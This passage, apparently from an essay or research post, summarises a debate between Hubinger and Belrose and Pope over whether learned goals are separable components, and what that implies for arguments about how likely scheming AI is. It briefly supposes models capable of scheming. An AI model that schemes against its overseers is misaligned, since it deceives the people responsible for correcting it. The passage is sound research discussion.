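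The two sides disagree about whether a goal is a separate component that can vary while the rest of the model stays the same. Hubinger's description-length argument assumes that it is, as a simplification. If this is roughly true, one can ask how much of the prior each possible goal receives. Belrose and Pope reject the assumption. They think a network learns many habits that depend on context, and that people use "goal" to describe the resulting behaviour. If they are right, there is no separate set of goals to count, and the question is how the behaviour in the training data extends to new situations. Sampling functions can't settle the disagreement, because two networks with the same outputs may differ in whether they contain such a component. Settling it would take evidence about the internal workings of models capable enough to scheme.
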